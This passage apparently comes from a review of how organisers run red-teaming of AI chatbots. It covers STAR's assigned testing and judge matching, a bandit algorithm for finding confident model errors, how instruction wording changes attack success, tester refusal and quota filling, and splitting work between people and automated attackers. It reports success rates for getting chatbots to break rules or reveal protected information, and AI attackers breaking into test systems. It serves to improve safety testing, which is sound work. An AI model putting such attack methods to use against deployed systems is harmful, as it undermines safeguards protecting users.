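| Largest themes | Malicious requests, explicit fiction, crime | Refusals and AI training, personal data, passwords | Gender stereotypes, racism, medicine |
| Share in the three largest clusters | 52% | 43% | 56% |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Share that would have to move to match users' flags | 70% | 55% | 69% |

The paper concludes that STAR gave the organisers more control over the subject without more clustering. The claim about control is well supported, since STAR's largest themes were ones its instructions named. The claim about clustering is roughly right, although STAR was slightly less even than the other two.

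STAR also matched users' complaints no better than the Anthropic exercise did. Only 52 of its 3,976 sampled conversations concerned advice and recommendations, a category that made up 30% of users' flags. Assignment filled the gaps on the organisers' list, which didn't include advice. Unlike some users, participants also couldn't upload documents, which may explain why none of the sampled conversations involved image analysis or software.

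The three exercises used different people and different chatbots, and the map may partly reflect the chatbots' writing styles. Every group in STAR worked with assigned parameters, so we can't tell from the comparison what the same people would have tested if left to choose.

#### Matching and arbitration

STAR normally gave conversations about a demographic group to judges from that group. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

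Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with about 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes. Judges often disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype promoted that stereotype. When they did, the third person usually weighed both arguments.

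Members of the targeted group also carried out half of the attacks on it, but they got the chatbot to break the assigned rule no more often than outsiders did (26% of the time, compared with 29%). An organiser therefore has good reason to match judges to groups but little reason to ask people to write abuse about themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that people who take part in this way need protections that respect their identities and working conditions, and a role beyond supplying data.

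The researchers spread attacks fairly evenly across groups, except where they couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. All participants lived in the United States and attacked the chatbot in English. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that people can keep only a few parameters in mind, and suggest that specialists may do better if they treat the instructions as optional.

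### Letting an algorithm choose what people check

Splitting checks evenly across the list wastes effort on parts that contain no failures. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses an algorithm that decides what people should check next based on what they have already found. People only label the inputs they are given, whereas in Beat the Machine they had to come up with the errors themselves.

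The algorithm starts with inputs that a model has confidently put in one class, such as all the pictures it labels as cats with at least 65% confidence. It sorts them into groups with similar features and confidence scores, favouring groups that are distinct from one another and easy to describe.

It then treats the groups as the slot machines in a multi-armed bandit, where the payoff is finding an error, minus a small charge for the cost of labelling. People first check one input from each group. After that, the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

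average payoff so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of checks in that group and *N* the number in all groups. The second term favours groups that people have rarely checked.

Suppose labelling is free and people have made 20 checks, finding five errors in ten checks of group A, one in eight of group B, and none in two of group C. The scores are 1.27, 0.99 and 1.73, so the next check goes to C, although nobody has found an error there. If two more checks of C find nothing, its score falls to 1.24 and the algorithm returns to A. The full version also gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked inputs.

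Assigning cases removes the incentive problem that exploration bonuses were meant to solve. Raters can earn the same wage whichever cases the algorithm assigns them, so the organiser bears the risk that a group contains no errors.

#### Results and assumptions

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, statements of fact and opinion, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They trained the picture model only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black, so it confidently labelled many dogs of other colours as cats. The algorithm checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs more than white cats. When it could check a fifth of the inputs, it did better than checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking inputs unlike the training data. On the Amazon reviews, an existing bandit method did slightly better than the new one when both used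 the same groups.

The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features reveal the clusters. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had removed whole subgroups from the training data, which made clusters very likely. The Amazon test was more natural, since the model was trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. If errors were spread evenly over the groups, the algorithm would do no better than chance. It would also work poorly if the errors shared something the features don't capture, such as sarcasm in a review represented only by a list of its words. The tests used the datasets' existing labels instead of human raters, so they don't show how well the method works when raters are tired or careless.

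The payoff doesn't encourage coverage because it counts the fiftieth misclassified white dog as much as the first, so the algorithm can keep returning to a known weakness until it runs out of examples. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest lowering the payoff for a type of error once people have found enough examples of it, which would work much better for finding neglected cases. The algorithm also searches only the inputs it is given. For a chatbot, these could be records of real conversations, which wouldn't include an attack that nobody had tried.

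### How instructions change the results

Testers receive their assignments as written instructions, and the wording can matter as well as the subject. In their review, Feffer and colleagues found 13 ways that red-teaming instructions differed, including length, examples and incentives.

The review contains little about which incentives work. It lists only two human exercises that relied on motives other than money. Some organisers appealed to people's wish to make AI safer. At least one competition gave no points for attacks that took too many conversation turns, which discourages people from looking for failures that emerge slowly.

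Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation with AI models as the testers. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried each attack on five chatbots. Another AI model judged the results, which were usable for 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts.

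| Success rate by kind of harm | Only the general harm named | Narrower type named | Specific example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the chatbot (1.31). If an organiser assigned cases and paid per success, people assigned psychological-harm cases could earn almost twice as much as those assigned physical-harm cases for the same effort. Hourly pay would avoid this gap.

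Attacks succeeded more often when the original instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). These comparisons are weaker because only two of the five original exercises had examples and only two had definitions, so something else about those exercises may explain the differences. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker.

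AI attackers don't get bored or care about money, so human testers might respond differently to the same instructions. More importantly, success rate doesn't measure coverage, because an attacker that repeats one reliable trick can score higher than one that finds ten different weaknesses. In the computer security tests in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), one AI model fully broke into a test system in 85% of its runs, while another did so in only 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The first model is better for confirming a known weakness and the second for finding more ways in, although several paths may exploit the same weakness.

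### What assigned testers still choose

An organiser can assign people a subject to test but can't easily make them test it carefully. People on a fixed wage have no financial reason to do more work than they enjoy. They can also refuse a case, do the minimum, or fill a quota with the easiest tests that count.

#### Refusal

STAR let people opt out of tasks. This is right when the material is upsetting, but it can leave the most disturbing cases with the fewest tests. Suppose an organiser divides 100 self-harm tests equally among its testers, and 60% of the testers refuse. Only 40 tests get done unless the organiser gives the other 60 to the testers who accepted, and each of them would then do two and a half times as many as planned.

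The work may then fall to whoever seems least likely to quit, as with the women who tested AI-generated pornography in *Organization Matters*. An organiser should record refusals by subject and fill the gaps some other way, without pressuring the people who remain.

#### Minimal compliance

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI tools suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, which the students were supposed to check.

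The students had an AI draft available for 160 of their reports and submitted 150 of those drafts unchanged. They also kept the AI's category for 264 of the 275 failures it flagged. Several complained that the AI flagged harmless replies, and one admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports. Some drafts may have needed no changes, so this doesn't prove that the students were careless. An organiser could check for carelessness by planting mistakes in a few drafts and paying people for catching them, as with hidden test items.

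#### Quota filling

Red-teamers can fill a quota of 50 tests on fraud with 50 versions of the same scam email. The share of tests on fraud then matches the target, but the organiser has learned very little. STAR leaves some room for this because it lets red-teamers choose the topic, and they can choose a similar one each time the same rule comes up. One remedy is to count at most, say, five tests of any one method towards the quota.

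Another option is to add a bonus for each distinct, confirmed failure within the assigned area. Testers can't earn this bonus by moving to an easier area, so it is less likely to harm coverage than a bonus they can earn anywhere. It can still draw them to the easiest failures within the area, and none of the studies above tested combining assigned areas with such a bonus.

### Which cases should go to people

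Some assigned cases don't need a person. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 security challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation worked best on challenges that required systematic searching, but on some that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster.

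The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own method, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled. The classification began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so it partly compared casual users with persistent ones. Mulla and colleagues work for the company that runs the platform. The platform's challenges had known goals, so the results provide little evidence about who finds kinds of failure that nobody has listed.

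Park and colleagues offer better evidence on variety because each student worked both with and without AI help. With help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of attack strategies per student from 2.5 to 3.3. The number of failure types barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.6. As a group, the students had already covered every listed strategy and failure type without AI, so the help mostly spread known methods to more of them.

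The attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when AI help was available and 4.4% when it wasn't, which suggests that students learned from the AI's suggestions. But six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. An organiser could reduce this by having people write down their own ideas before showing them any from the AI.

People can also improve on what a machine suggests. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), software rewrote attacks as if different kinds of people had written them. All 11 participants in this small study developed these versions into successful attacks, and even unrealistic versions could be useful. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) found that an automated system succeeded more often with attack methods from both people and AI than with methods from either alone. Neither study shows that combining human and AI contributions finds more kinds of failure.

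#### A division of work

Automated testers suit failures that the organiser can name and a program can check, such as an AI agent leaking a password, especially if finding them takes thousands of attempts. People are more useful where the harm depends on who is asking and why, or where nobody has yet described the failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise describes manual work as critical for finding new kinds of attack, even as automation becomes more common. But automated attackers are improving, and the more advanced attacker succeeded more often in the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, so an organiser should expect to revise this division of work regularly.

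People and programs can also take turns. Once a person has noticed a failure, such as invented legal cases, a program can measure how often it happens, and people can check a sample of the answers. Automation can spare people from writing abusive prompts, but someone still has to read some of the results. Feffer and colleagues encountered accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their own results.

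This division also changes what people should earn bonuses for. An organiser could run the automated tests first and pay bonuses only for failures those tests missed. Easy insults would no longer earn a bonus, so people would have a reason to look elsewhere. Unlike the novelty bonuses in the 2025 experiments, this bonus wouldn't shrink whenever another tester submitted something similar, though the organiser would still need a rule for duplicates.

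Machines could take away all the easy cases on which new red-teamers learn. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement people's judgement and leave them room to develop their skills. An organiser who will need experts for the hard cases should therefore pay beginners to practise on some easy ones, even when a machine could test those cases more cheaply.
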